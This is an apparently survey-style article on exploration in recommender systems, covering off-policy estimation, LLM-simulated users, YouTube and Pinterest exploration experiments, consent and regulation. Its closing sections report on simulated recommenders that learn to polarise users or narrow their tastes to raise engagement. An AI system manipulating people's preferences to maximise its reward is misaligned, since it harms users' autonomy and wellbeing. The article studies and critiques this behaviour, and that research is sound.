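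Learning from logs therefore still depends on earlier exploration, in which some users saw recommendations that were not the best guess at the time. In the bank's campaign, about 20,000 of the 200,000 visits had received random offers, and the evaluation used those visits. YouTube randomises some of its recommendations partly for this reason.

Rawat describes a Meta project that used logged data to improve its software for bidding on advertising space. To get useful data, Meta explored by adding random noise to its bids on part of its traffic for two weeks, which lowered performance there by about half a percent. The resulting policy improved Meta's performance metric by 0.16% to 0.17% in two live tests, each covering about 50 billion advert displays. That gain is smaller per advert than the loss from the noise, but it continues for as long as the policy runs.

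A company can make its future logs more useful by recording the probability of every choice. Facebook's platform for notifications does this, according to Rawat. The YouTube team could not, because it didn't control many of the systems that fed its log. Chen and colleagues instead estimated the probabilities from the log. Such estimates can mislead if the old systems used information about users that the log doesn't contain. For example, if an editor showed a film only to people who had asked for it, the log would make the film look popular with everyone.

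### Combining the log with a model of the user

A company can also train a model of users on the log and use it to predict how they would respond to a new policy. These predictions vary less than importance-weighted averages, but errors in the model bias them. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it.

Suppose a music service wants to know how often users would like a certain song if it always played that song next. The old policy played it 10% of the time, so in 1,000 logged steps it came up 100 times, and users liked it 60 times. The true rate is therefore about 60%. The user model predicts 50%. The doubly robust estimate is

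0.5 + (10 × 60 − 10 × 100 × 0.5)/1,000 = 0.6,

where 10 is the weight, 1 divided by 0.1. If the service wrongly believes that the old policy played the song 20% of the time, the weight becomes 5. Importance sampling then gives 0.30, but the doubly robust estimate is 0.55. If the user model had predicted 60% correctly, the doubly robust estimate would have been 0.60 with either weight.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole music sessions, using a public streaming log. A track earns 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for the share the user listened to. During training, the method keeps the ratios for several recommendations in a row instead of YouTube's single one, up to a limit that controls the noise. This did better than the single ratio, and the trained policy had a higher estimated reward per session than systems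 that only predict the next track.

They also used their user model to simulate the rest of the session after each candidate track, and chose the track with the best predicted outcome. More simulation led to higher predicted rewards. But they used the same model to choose the tracks and to score them, so its errors would raise the score too, as with the shopping app's planner in the previous section. Matveev and colleagues did not test any of this on live listeners.

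### Language models as stand-in users

In 2018 Chen and colleagues considered it impossible to simulate realistic responses to recommendations. Language models have revived the idea of simulation because they can read item descriptions and give plausible reactions to items that don't appear in any log.

Wang, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems*, use a language model to train a policy before launch, to spare the first real users the bad recommendations of an untrained system. The language model receives a user's history and ten candidate items and picks the one the user would probably want, or none. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a pick and 0 for "none". This led to better early recommendations in three simulated environments, based on data about music, industrial products and coats. Models of users generated the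 responses in those environments, so no real person saw a recommendation.

Other researchers use simulated users to predict the results of live tests. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, generate a daily schedule for each simulated person, with places, moods and a budget, so that someone might look for a restaurant because they are hungry after work. The simulated users recognised 79% of the films that the real user had rated when those films made up half of a list, but only 38% when they made up a tenth. Another language model judged the simulated behaviour very human-like, which is weak evidence about how real people act. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) adds images and a model of fatigue, because earlier simulators mostly gave the language model a simplified text version of the page.

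The most useful way to check a user simulator is against past experiments. *AlignUSER* (2026) uses 55 old live tests from a food recommendation platform, each comparing several recommendation strategies. The simulator predicts the average number of pages users visit under each strategy, and the researchers measure how well its ranking of the strategies matches the real one. Bougie and colleagues report that settings they tuned on simulated users also increased the engagement of real users.

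A simulator that passes such a check can help a company decide which policies to try first and identify obviously bad ones with little effort. But a correct ranking doesn't establish how large an effect will be, and it is only weak evidence about policies unlike those in the old tests or outcomes the tests didn't measure. For example, a simulator that ranks policies well by pages visited in a week could be wrong about which ones people will still be happy with after a year.

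A simulator that produces a good ranking may still predict individuals poorly. In the *AlignUSER* comparison, general-purpose models from late 2024 and early 2025 correctly predicted a person's next action on a shopping site 8% to 22% of the time, and two specialised simulators reached about 23%. Newer models may do better. Individual errors can cancel out in an average over thousands of users, but they matter if the company wants to know how a policy would treat an unusual customer.

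A language model's answer is also a guess about a user, so it serves as a prior, not a new observation. Training on wrong guesses can produce a policy that never shows some people what they would have liked, and the live system's log will then contain no evidence of the mistake. Wang, Karatzoglou and colleagues recognise that a policy trained this way may explore too little after launch. One version of their method therefore freezes the pre-trained policy and adds a second that learns from users' responses. The frozen policy chooses most of the early recommendations, and the second gradually takes over.

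## Live exploration on YouTube and Pinterest

YouTube's off-policy correction can only reweight responses in its log, and the log has none for a video posted an hour ago. On services that receive millions of uploads a day, the main unknown is therefore often the item, not the user. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *user exploration*, which looks for new interests in a person, from *item exploration*, which gives new or little-seen items a chance to find an audience.

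In the parametrised user model, only one person's responses give evidence about θ. The unknown number for a video might be the share of viewers it satisfies, and a hundred people can reveal a good deal about that by watching the video once each. A tourist who follows a poor suggestion gets better ones for the rest of the trip, but someone who watches a dull new video mainly helps later viewers avoid it, and benefits only because other people are testing videos too.

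### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares their responses. Suppose version A reserves some recommendations for new videos and version B does not. Users of A watch some poor videos and discover an excellent cooking channel. Both versions draw on the same catalogue, so B soon recommends the channel too, and its users benefit without having watched the poor videos. The test therefore measures the harm from exploration but misses most of the benefit.

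A small test also gives each new video too few trial views. Suppose there are a million new videos and 100 million users each watch one of them a day. Each video then gets 100 trial views a day, but only five if the test includes 5% of users and still covers every video.

Su and colleagues solved both problems by splitting the users and the videos together. For example, 5% of users might get a system that explores a random 5% of the videos, so each video again gets 100 trial views. Another 5% of users get a different 5% of the videos and a system without exploration. Neither group sees the other's videos, so the group without exploration can't benefit from what the other group's exploration finds. They often kept all of a creator's videos in the same group, because success with one video can help the others.

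This experiment ran on Google's short-video service. The control system had no explicit exploration. The other system reserved some places for videos that were new or had received few positive responses, and filled the rest as before. A video left the trial phase after a set number of positive interactions. The team counted only later interactions, so the reserved places could not directly inflate the results.

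| Positive interactions after the trial phase | Time allowed | Change in the number of videos that got there |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The gain stayed near 50% at the higher levels instead of shrinking towards zero, so the system was finding future hits as well as helping mediocre videos pass a low threshold. The short-term gap between the groups widened during the experiment. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploring group producing more videos that found an audience.

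### From a larger catalogue to satisfied users

More successful videos are good for creators, but viewers may not notice the difference. In a second experiment, the team hid a random share of the catalogue from each user for four weeks. Each user's reduced catalogue stayed the same, and the ranking system received as many candidates as before. The team measured how many people per day had a satisfying interaction, according to a model that predicts answers to satisfaction surveys. This measure reflects whether people were glad afterwards better than a count of clicks does.

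The number of satisfied users fell, and the loss grew over the four weeks, roughly in proportion to the reduction in the number of videos that could find an audience. Su and colleagues infer that a larger catalogue would satisfy more people, although they expect the benefit to level off at some size. This does not necessarily follow, because the filter removed established favourites as well as obscure videos, and viewers may miss the favourites more than they would value the additional videos that exploration finds.

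Exploration also improves the data that train the ranking model. In an ordinary test, both groups get this benefit because their responses normally train the same model. The team therefore trained one model on responses to an exploring system and another on responses to the usual system, then served both without exploration. Users of the first model were more satisfied, and the gap kept growing over three months.

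### Posterior sampling inside a ranking system

Reserved places are a crude way to explore. The team also tested a *neural linear bandit*, which applies posterior sampling to the scores of an existing neural network. The network turns each pair of user and video into a list of numbers, φ, and predicts whether the user will finish the video. The bandit draws a score from a bell curve centred on that prediction, with variance

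σ²φᵀΣ⁻¹φ.

Here σ² sets the overall amount of exploration, and the matrix Σ accumulates φφᵀ over past data, so the variance is small for pairs similar to many the system has already seen. If the network scores a familiar video at 0.50 with almost no uncertainty, and a new one at 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the new video ranks higher about 31% of the time.

The variance was higher for newer and less popular videos, with rank correlations of −0.35 for a video's age and −0.26 for its popularity. Its correlation with user activity was only 0.02, so the uncertainty was much more about videos than about users.

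In a six-week A/B test on 0.3% of traffic, positive interactions with fresh videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how recent the videos were. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied users per day rose. Exploration therefore doesn't always visibly hurt short-term results. Su and colleagues suggest that people who watch short videos particularly like new ones, which may not hold for films or books. In a separate test that split both users and videos, about 5% more videos found an audience, a much smaller gain than from the reserved places.

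### Finding viewers for a video

A recommender normally looks for the best video for a given viewer. A good new video can then have its first showings to the wrong people, get poor responses and disappear. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to YouTube's exploration system to prevent this. The filter removes a new video from a user's candidates if

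the user's predicted chance of being satisfied < μ − 2σ,

where μ is the system's estimate of the share of viewers the video satisfies and σ is the standard deviation of that estimate. Both come from a Beta distribution, which the system updates by counting satisfied and unsatisfied viewers.

Suppose the system starts with every satisfaction rate equally likely, and five of the first ten viewers are satisfied. The cutoff is then 22%, and someone with a predicted chance of 35% still sees the video. After 50 of 100 viewers are satisfied, the cutoff is 40%, and the same person no longer sees it. Because the filter compares people with each video's own audience, it can hide a video someone has a 35% chance of liking and keep one they have an 8% chance of liking, if few other people like the second one.

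Viewers nevertheless seem to have gained on average. In the live test, exploratory showings fell by 20%, the recommendable catalogue grew by 10%, and two measures of user satisfaction rose by 50% and 40%. There were therefore about 38% more recommendable videos per exploratory showing. If the satisfaction figures are rates per showing, cutting a fifth of the showings could raise them by at most 25%, even if viewers had liked none of the videos in those showings. The rest of the rise would have to come from showing new videos to people they suit better.

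### Pinterest's long-term holdout

Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe the exploration system at Pinterest, where more than half a billion people look for images, products and ideas, called Pins. They considered the design that splits users and items, and raised three objections:

- Pinterest would have to divide many separate collections of images, videos and products consistently across its home feed, its search page and its page of related Pins, which would cost too much.
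- People who see only a small share of the catalogue don't behave like ordinary users, so the test cannot measure accurately how a change affects them.
- The smaller catalogue makes the service worse for them, which limits how many such tests a company can run at once.

In the YouTube experiment with hidden videos, people with a reduced catalogue were less satisfied, which supports the last two objections. The split design is still the cleaner way to count how many items succeed.

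Pinterest instead keeps a long-term *holdout*, a group of users who see only Pins created before the experiment began. The comparison group also sees new Pins, but the system removes an equal number of random Pins from its catalogue, so both groups choose from equally many. Gudmundsson and colleagues report that exploration had a short-term downside, but that later gains in retention outweighed it.

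Holdout results take months, so the team also counts how many Pins *graduate*, meaning they collect a set number of positive responses within a set number of days of arrival. The team chose the number of responses at which a Pin's engagement rate becomes predictable. Exploration also ends for a Pin if even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is below a minimum. For example, suppose the minimum is 0.5% and a Pin has two saves in 1,000 views. An estimate two standard deviations above its observed rate is about 0.48%, so the system stops testing it.

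For everyday decisions, Pinterest runs ordinary A/B tests and measures how often people respond positively to Pins that have neither graduated nor failed. Some benefit can leak to the control group, which would make a change look less useful than it is. Gudmundsson and colleagues consider this effect minimal, because Pins that graduate drop out of the measure by the next day and the two groups mostly see different Pins.

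Between 2024 and 2025, the number of graduated Pins rose by 41%. The extra sessions from new content, as measured by the holdout, grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. These percentages refer to the extra sessions, not total sessions, so if new Pins added 2.0% to sessions in one year, 24% growth would mean they added about 2.5% in the next. The comparison between years is not randomised, so better uploads or other changes to the service could explain part of the growth.

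Much of Pinterest's progress came from correcting its models rather than from explicit exploration. Its ranking models relied heavily on past engagement and therefore underestimated new Pins. The team added better descriptions of the images and randomly hid engagement counts during training, which made the models rely more on content. On the page of related Pins, these and other feature improvements raised engagement with under-explored Pins by 18.5%. An optimistic bonus of α/√(1 + β × impressions) raised it by 3.1%, and a neural linear version added another 5.3%. With β = 0.01, the simple bonus halves after 300 impressions. Exploration can eventually correct a model that is biased against new items, but each correction gives some users a worse recommendation, so it is better to fix the model first.

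### When more novelty stops helping

The platform trials report averages, but people differ in how much unfamiliar material they want. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define *exploration saturation* as the point beyond which more exploration no longer increases a user's expected benefit. They looked for this point in a million film ratings and 19 million records of music listening. For each of four standard recommendation methods, they grouped the recommendation lists by variety and checked how often a list contained the item the person chose next.

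On the music data, one method did steadily worse as variety increased, while another improved at first and then levelled off. The film results were flatter. Users with short histories reached saturation earlier, which suggests that giving everyone the same amount of novelty puts these users at a disadvantage.

The study is weak evidence about what people would enjoy because it used only old records. If someone never came across an item they would have loved, recommending it counts as a miss. The study also relied on differences in variety that happened to arise among the methods' recommendations, rather than randomising variety.

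The finding about short histories may partly come from how the study detects saturation. It places a user's saturation point at the first level of exploration where the benefit fails to rise. Suppose more variety raises a person's hit rate from 10% to 15%. With two recorded choices at each level, there is a 77% chance that the person's hits fail to rise and the method reports saturation. With 20, the chance is 41%. Users with short histories would therefore tend to appear to saturate early even if everyone had the same tolerance for novelty.

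### An exploration switch

One way to deal with such differences is to let users turn exploration on or off, as in the film recommender proposed in *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025). The system groups films by the meaning of their descriptions. With exploration off, it recommends films from the three groups the user has watched most often recently. With exploration on, about two thirds of the list comes from other groups.

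Bianchi tested the switch with 300 simulated users. A language model received a viewing history and chose between two lists, one made with exploration and one without.

| Films in the history | Films in each list | Simulated users who preferred exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 48.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 37.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 72.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 60.8% |

The preference for exploration among users with long histories fits the findings of Ayiku and colleagues. But both kinds of list were poor, with at most 3% containing a film that the real person behind the history had rated highly, compared with 65% to 80% for a standard method. Bianchi suggests ranking the films within each group by predicted appeal, and acknowledges that the test still needs real users.

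Pinterest already offers a related control. According to the company's *New ways to control the ideas you see in your home feed*, its home feed tuner lets people change the boards, topics and recent history behind their recommendations. The tuner corrects the system's estimate of their tastes, whereas Bianchi's switch changes how far recommendations depart from those tastes.

An off switch works well for user exploration, because the person who puts up with the unfamiliar film also benefits from what the system learns. People could turn off item exploration and still enjoy the videos that others discovered. If only one user in ten left it on, each would have to watch ten times as many untested videos to keep the catalogue growing at the same rate. A platform could avoid this by letting people reduce their share of untested videos but not eliminate it.

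### Experiments on people who have not agreed

According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media platforms do not ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests, although the risk is usually minimal. Medicine has much stricter rules, which *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces to the outrage over Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study. The article objects that social media companies experiment constantly without comparable checks.

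The bioethicist Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, defends some experiments without consent. Suppose an employer may send all its staff either a letter about retirement savings that mentions what their colleagues save or one that doesn't. Meyer argues that it may then also send each letter to a random half of the staff to learn which one helps. Many people would object to the test but to neither letter on its own, and Meyer calls this the *A/B illusion*. A company that skips the test still affects people but never finds out how.

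Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests of a practice's effects on the people subject to it, where asking for consent would spoil the results. The legal scholar Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from their customers. Meyer, who supports review by a board beforehand and telling participants afterwards, replied that the argument does not cover such tests.

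Item exploration meets several of these conditions. One unfamiliar video seldom does harm, and regular users benefit from a better catalogue. But the employer has no idea which letter is better, whereas an exploring recommender often shows a video that it predicts the viewer will like less than an available alternative. The viewer gives something up for the benefit of others, and the argument from two equally acceptable letters doesn't fully justify that.

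Platforms can reply that there is no neutral alternative to exploration. Su and colleagues argue that a system which only exploits learns from responses to its own choices, so people see an ever narrower range of content and much of the catalogue remains undiscovered. Users haven't consented to that either. This is a good argument against banning exploration, but a weaker one against telling users about it or giving them some control, because a platform can explain its exploration and keep exploring.

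Researchers disagree about how common the A/B illusion is. Mazar and colleagues repeated the original study, ran six variations, and concluded that the effect was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the direct repetition did reproduce the effect, and that the variations changed the scenarios in several ways, for example by asking participants to rate several hospitals. Resolving this disagreement would show how people react to experiments, but not whether platforms should ask people before experimenting on them.

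Automated exploration is harder to oversee than the retirement letters. An exploration algorithm runs continuously and may choose a different item for every person, whereas an ordinary test has a beginning, an end and a few conditions that a reviewer can read in advance. Bird, Barocas and colleagues warn in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that autonomous experimentation carries its own risks and raises urgent questions in areas such as transport and healthcare.

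Lawmakers have mostly had ordinary tests in mind. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires platforms to publish a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, including its conditions and its effects on whether people see content they consider low in quality or contrary to their stated preferences. This clause, which a 2026 amendment keeps, would clearly apply to the YouTube and Pinterest tests if they included enough users in the state, but it is less clear how a platform would describe the "conditions" of an algorithm that never stops exploring.

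The DETOUR Act, a federal bill, would have required large platforms to get informed consent for behavioural experiments, disclose them at least every 90 days and set up an internal review board, according to Senator Thune's office (2021). The 2023 version is defunct, according to AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023). Meyer points out that boards made up only of company insiders lack the independent view that university boards get from at least one outside member. For an exploration algorithm, a review board could review the rules, such as which items are eligible and how much exploration any one person receives, instead of the individual choices.

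### Caps on exploratory traffic

Google's engineers already limit exploration, mainly for efficiency. In *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024), Wang, Jiao and colleagues start with a fixed budget of exploratory showings and a ceiling on their total cost. An equal share for every new video would waste showings on videos that would succeed anyway and on others that never will. They therefore train a model to predict the chance that a video will find an audience after a given number of showings, and set a minimum and a maximum per video:

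- Videos that are very likely to succeed get only as many showings as the model thinks they need.
- Videos with a moderate chance get the maximum.
- Videos with a low chance get showings in proportion to viewers' responses, in case the model is wrong about them.

Pinterest removes Pins that violate its policies before exploration begins. In search, it gives the exploration bonus only to Pins that are relevant enough to the query. It also launches changes only if overall engagement doesn't fall too much.

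None of these limits controls how many untested items each person sees. If 2% of all recommendations are exploratory, some people might still get 20%, and this would hardly change average engagement. In Su and colleagues' system, uncertainty was about equal for active and inactive users, so neither group probably received a larger share of the tests, but another algorithm might concentrate its tests on newcomers. A cap for each person, such as one untested item in every twenty, would prevent this. It would slow the discovery of new items only to the extent that the system had relied on a few people for most of its tests.

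## Simulated recommenders that change what users want

A film recommender that plans ahead may accept one poor rating for a drama because watching it will make the viewer enjoy later dramas more. The same planning can also lead it to cultivate tastes that users did not ask for. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants caused by what the system shows them. It differs from boredom, which fades after a break, and from spontaneous drift, which has causes outside the recommender.

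### When a narrower taste earns more clicks

Suppose a news app can show a reader either a varied mix of stories or narrow content, such as reports on a single political feud. If the reader's tastes are varied, each showing of narrow content has a 10% chance of narrowing them. Once they have narrowed, each showing of the varied mix has a 10% chance of making them varied again.

| Reader's taste | Clicks on the varied mix | Clicks on narrow content |
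|---|---|---|
| Varied | 50% | 30% |
| Narrowed | 20% | 80% |

A myopic policy shows a new reader the varied mix and gets 0.5 clicks per recommendation indefinitely. A policy that always shows narrow content gets only 0.3 at first. The reader's preferences change after ten showings on average, during which this policy gets an average of two fewer clicks than the myopic one. It then gets 0.8 clicks per recommendation for as long as the reader stays, the highest long-run rate any policy can achieve.

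If the app can tell when a reader's taste has changed, it gains clicks on average by trying to narrow that taste whenever at least eight recommendations remain. The next recommendation loses 0.2 clicks, but a 10% chance of getting 0.3 more clicks on each of the following seven adds 0.21 on average.

Regret measures how far each app falls short of the best long-run average, 0.8 clicks per recommendation. The app that always shows narrow content loses 0.5 clicks on each of about ten recommendations, a total of five however long the reader stays. An app that keeps to the varied mix loses 0.3 clicks on every recommendation, or 300 after 1,000 recommendations. Regret therefore ranks the app that leaves its readers' tastes alone as the worse of the two.

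Each taste can turn into the other, so the MDP is weakly communicating and the standard theorems apply. Any algorithm that guarantees regret growing more slowly than time must therefore narrow the reader's taste. To get within 0.01 clicks per step of the optimum, it has to spend at least 29 steps in 30 showing narrow content to a reader whose taste is already narrow.

Exploration can cause the same harm. If an app has no data on whether narrow content changes readers' tastes, it can test this only by showing them that content and checking whether clicks rise, so any change in taste happens before the app can detect it.

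All these figures value a click by the reader's taste at the time. Judged by the original taste, the varied mix is worth 0.5 and narrow content 0.3, so it is the narrowing app that loses 0.2 per recommendation. More data cannot settle which measure is right. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) similarly distinguishes what the platform loses by recommending badly, which bandit research calls regret, from what the user loses by following a recommendation.

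### A simulated feed that polarises its users

An algorithm can discover such a strategy without anyone programming it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) defines *user tampering* as influencing a user's opinions through recommendations in order to increase long-term engagement. Its test compares the learned policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences. If the two differ in some state, the learned policy exploits tampering. The news app's long-run policy does, because it would always show the varied mix if recommendations did not affect taste.

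Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a feed that shows each user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts at first and on 10% of the others. Whenever users see a post from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is based on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

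The feed was trained with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state by trial and error. The basic version was chosen over the neural-network version common in industry because it provably converges to the best policy, so if the feed had turned out to be harmless, incomplete training could not have been the reason.

For left-wing users, the learned policy had three stages:

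1. In the first quarter of the posts, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing content, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it was dealing with.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often.

Right-wing users got the same treatment with the political sides reversed. Centrists, whose tastes the feed could not change, got centrist posts. The same three stages appeared with user profiles that were not used in training.

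The arithmetic is similar to the news app example. Suppose seven right-wing posts raise a strong-left user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to the limit of 75%. The recommender loses about two clicks by showing them, but the 15 left-wing posts that follow get about five more clicks than they would have at 40%.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that showed random posts for the first third of the run and then only posts from the source with the best results. It earned nearly as much reward as the trained policy. They conclude that safer policies were available with little loss of reward and that training still kept converging on the unsafe one. But a third of the random posts come from the opposing side, so the crude rule also polarises users to some extent, and part of its reward may come from that.

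The simulation shows that, given its polarisation rule, a standard algorithm can learn from clicks alone which way to push each user. It can't show that real people respond as the rule assumes, since its designers wrote the rule themselves. They describe it as greatly simplified.

### Predicting the shift before launch

If a company could forecast a shift, it could decide not to launch the policy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this with logged data:

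1. Train a neural network on what past systems showed and what users chose, so that it infers each user's changing preferences.
2. Simulate the same users under the new policy, adding each predicted choice to the history before predicting the next.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with *safe shifts*, which are changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful.

They use two kinds of safe shift. One is no change at all, and the other is the *natural* shift, meaning how preferences would evolve without the recommender's influence. They approximate the natural shift with a system that recommends at random. They then score the items a user picks under the new policy separately by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations.

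The team simulated users so that it could check the method against their true preferences. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy more easily. Users whose preferences were near either of two directions chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The network learned from 7,500 logged sequences of ten choices each. The table shows the results for policies trained directly on the simulated users.

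| Policy | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% over the myopic policy, but the items users ended up choosing would have been worth nothing to them under their original preferences. The penalised policies maximise the sum of the three scores, so the high sums in the last two rows are expected. The more informative result is that the penalty reduced the planner's engagement by 30%, to below that of the unpenalised myopic policy.

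A real company would have to train and test its policies on the learned user model. A penalised planner trained only on that model still scored 15.52 with the simulated users, close to the 16.05 in the table. The model also ranked the policies correctly, but it predicted a sum of 7.17 for the harmful one, an unpenalised planner whose true sum was 3.36. A designer could therefore use the model to compare policies, but not to decide whether a single policy is safe enough.

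### Tastes that move towards what people see

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study the problem mathematically. An arrow p of length 1 represents a user's taste, and an arrow q of length 1 represents each item. The user's affinity for an item is the product pᵀq, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the taste becomes

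p + η(pᵀq)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η measures how impressionable the user is. Items the user likes pull the taste towards them, and items the user dislikes push it away.

Suppose η = 0.1 and the system keeps recommending one item whose arrow is 60° from the user's taste. The affinity rises from 0.5 to 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty. Total regret, measured against a perfect affinity of 1, levels off at about 4.5. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeatedly recommending any item the user likes even slightly gives constant regret, so the system hardly has to learn anything about the person. If it has only a few items, many users' tastes converge on those items.

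The result reverses when the goal is to keep the user's taste unchanged. The taste ends up 60° from where it started. Each step's regret is now 1 minus the agreement between the current and original tastes, so total regret grows by about 0.5 per step. Repeating any single item that doesn't exactly match the original taste makes this total grow in proportion to time.

Random variation can prevent the drift. If the system chooses at random between two items, 30° to either side of the user's taste, their pulls cancel out on average. Keeping the taste unchanged in this way lowers the user's affinity for each item from 1 to about 0.87. Regret against the original taste then grows only like log T, provided that the catalogue contains suitable items, users become less impressionable over time, and the system knows the original taste. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions for recovering that taste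 from ratings, although every rating after the first comes from a taste that earlier recommendations have moved.

In later work, users choose from a menu, and their choices change what they prefer next. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022) proves that, against some benchmarks, regret must grow in proportion to time. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023) shows that regret can grow more slowly, even measured against nearly any mix of items, when users' memory of past items fades. This guarantee is worrying if the user's original taste matters, because to compete with a mix the user would not have chosen at the outset, the algorithm has to change what they choose.

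### How realistic the assumed changes are

Every simulation above assumes a rule for how tastes change. Psychology gives some support to the general idea that they do change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) reviews the *mere-exposure effect*, the tendency to like familiar things more. In research on adverts and audiovisual content, each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

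The political evidence is weaker. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and gave some participants more partisan recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they found no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. This is good evidence against changes as fast as the simulated ones. If each narrow item had a 10% chance of changing someone's taste, five items would change 41% of people, and they would very probably have detected that in a study of this size.

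The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* is not strong evidence against slow changes in what users want, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average. Suppose each recommended item has a 0.1% chance of changing a person. Five items would change about one person in 200, which is too few to detect, but five a day for a year would change 84%. The recommender would also still have an incentive to narrow the interests of any reader with more than about 670 recommendations to come, which is four and a half months at that pace.

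A second objection is that users can resist these changes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who cut back on recommended content to return to their original opinions. The model draws on surveys in which users reported choosing content strategically, and on the psychological theory that people drift back to a baseline after a temporary change. But people can deliberately resist a shift only if they notice it, and using the service less itself makes them worse off.

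Apparent shifts in taste can also come from the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a temporary boost for some videos can have lasting effects because users' responses feed into the recommender's later choices. Someone may then keep watching such videos because the system has updated its estimate of their taste, even though their taste is the same. The remedy in that case is to correct the estimate.

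Newer simulations replace the fixed rules with language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a profile based on a real person's history, a memory of recent choices, and periodic reflections that revise their interests. These users can change in more varied ways than users represented by a vector. But their behavior needs to be checked against that of real people, as does the behavior of the simulated users that companies use to predict the results of live tests.

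### Systems that do not plan ahead

A myopic system never gives up clicks now to change a user for later, but it can still change users. It is safe in the news app only because varied readers happen to prefer the varied mix. If they clicked on narrow content 55% of the time at first, a myopic app would show it from the start, and 88% of readers would have a narrowed taste after 20 recommendations. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic policy also moved users in the same direction as the planner, though less far.

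A short horizon can cause harm that a long one would avoid. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always recommends clickbait, while one that looks further ahead stops once the lost trust outweighs the value of the clicks. YouTube's interest in longer horizons came partly from this problem.

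Planning still makes one kind of influence worse, because it gives the system a reason to accept less reward now in order to shift a user's tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove this for models with two tastes and a one-way, predictable change between them. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, influencing the user is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. The news app's changes are random and reversible, but the same reasoning applies.

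### Which shifts are harmful

People also acquire tastes that they value. The news app could offer opera instead of the political feud, with newcomers enjoying it 30% of the time at first and 80% of the time after about ten evenings. The numbers, the best policy and the regret would be the same as before, but many people would thank a service that introduced them to opera. The 2024 paper makes this point with a user named Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. With a different story and the same mathematics, the influence can look desirable. A rule that uses only click rates therefore cannot distinguish a harmful shift from a welcome one.

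Click data doesn't show what a person thinks of a change in their preferences. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), the harm comes from recommendations that conflict with a person's *second-order desires*, which are desires about what to want. For example, someone may watch a video because it is eye-catching and still not want to be a person who watches such videos.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preventing all influence is impossible because people always form their preferences partly through interaction with the world. They propose limits on the influence instead. One of these, *reflective endorsement*, requires that people not be too dissatisfied when they look back on what happened with the preferences they have at the end. The news app would pass this test, since a reader whose taste has narrowed may be content. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it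 with other limits, including one on conflict between a person's short-term wants and their longer-term commitments.

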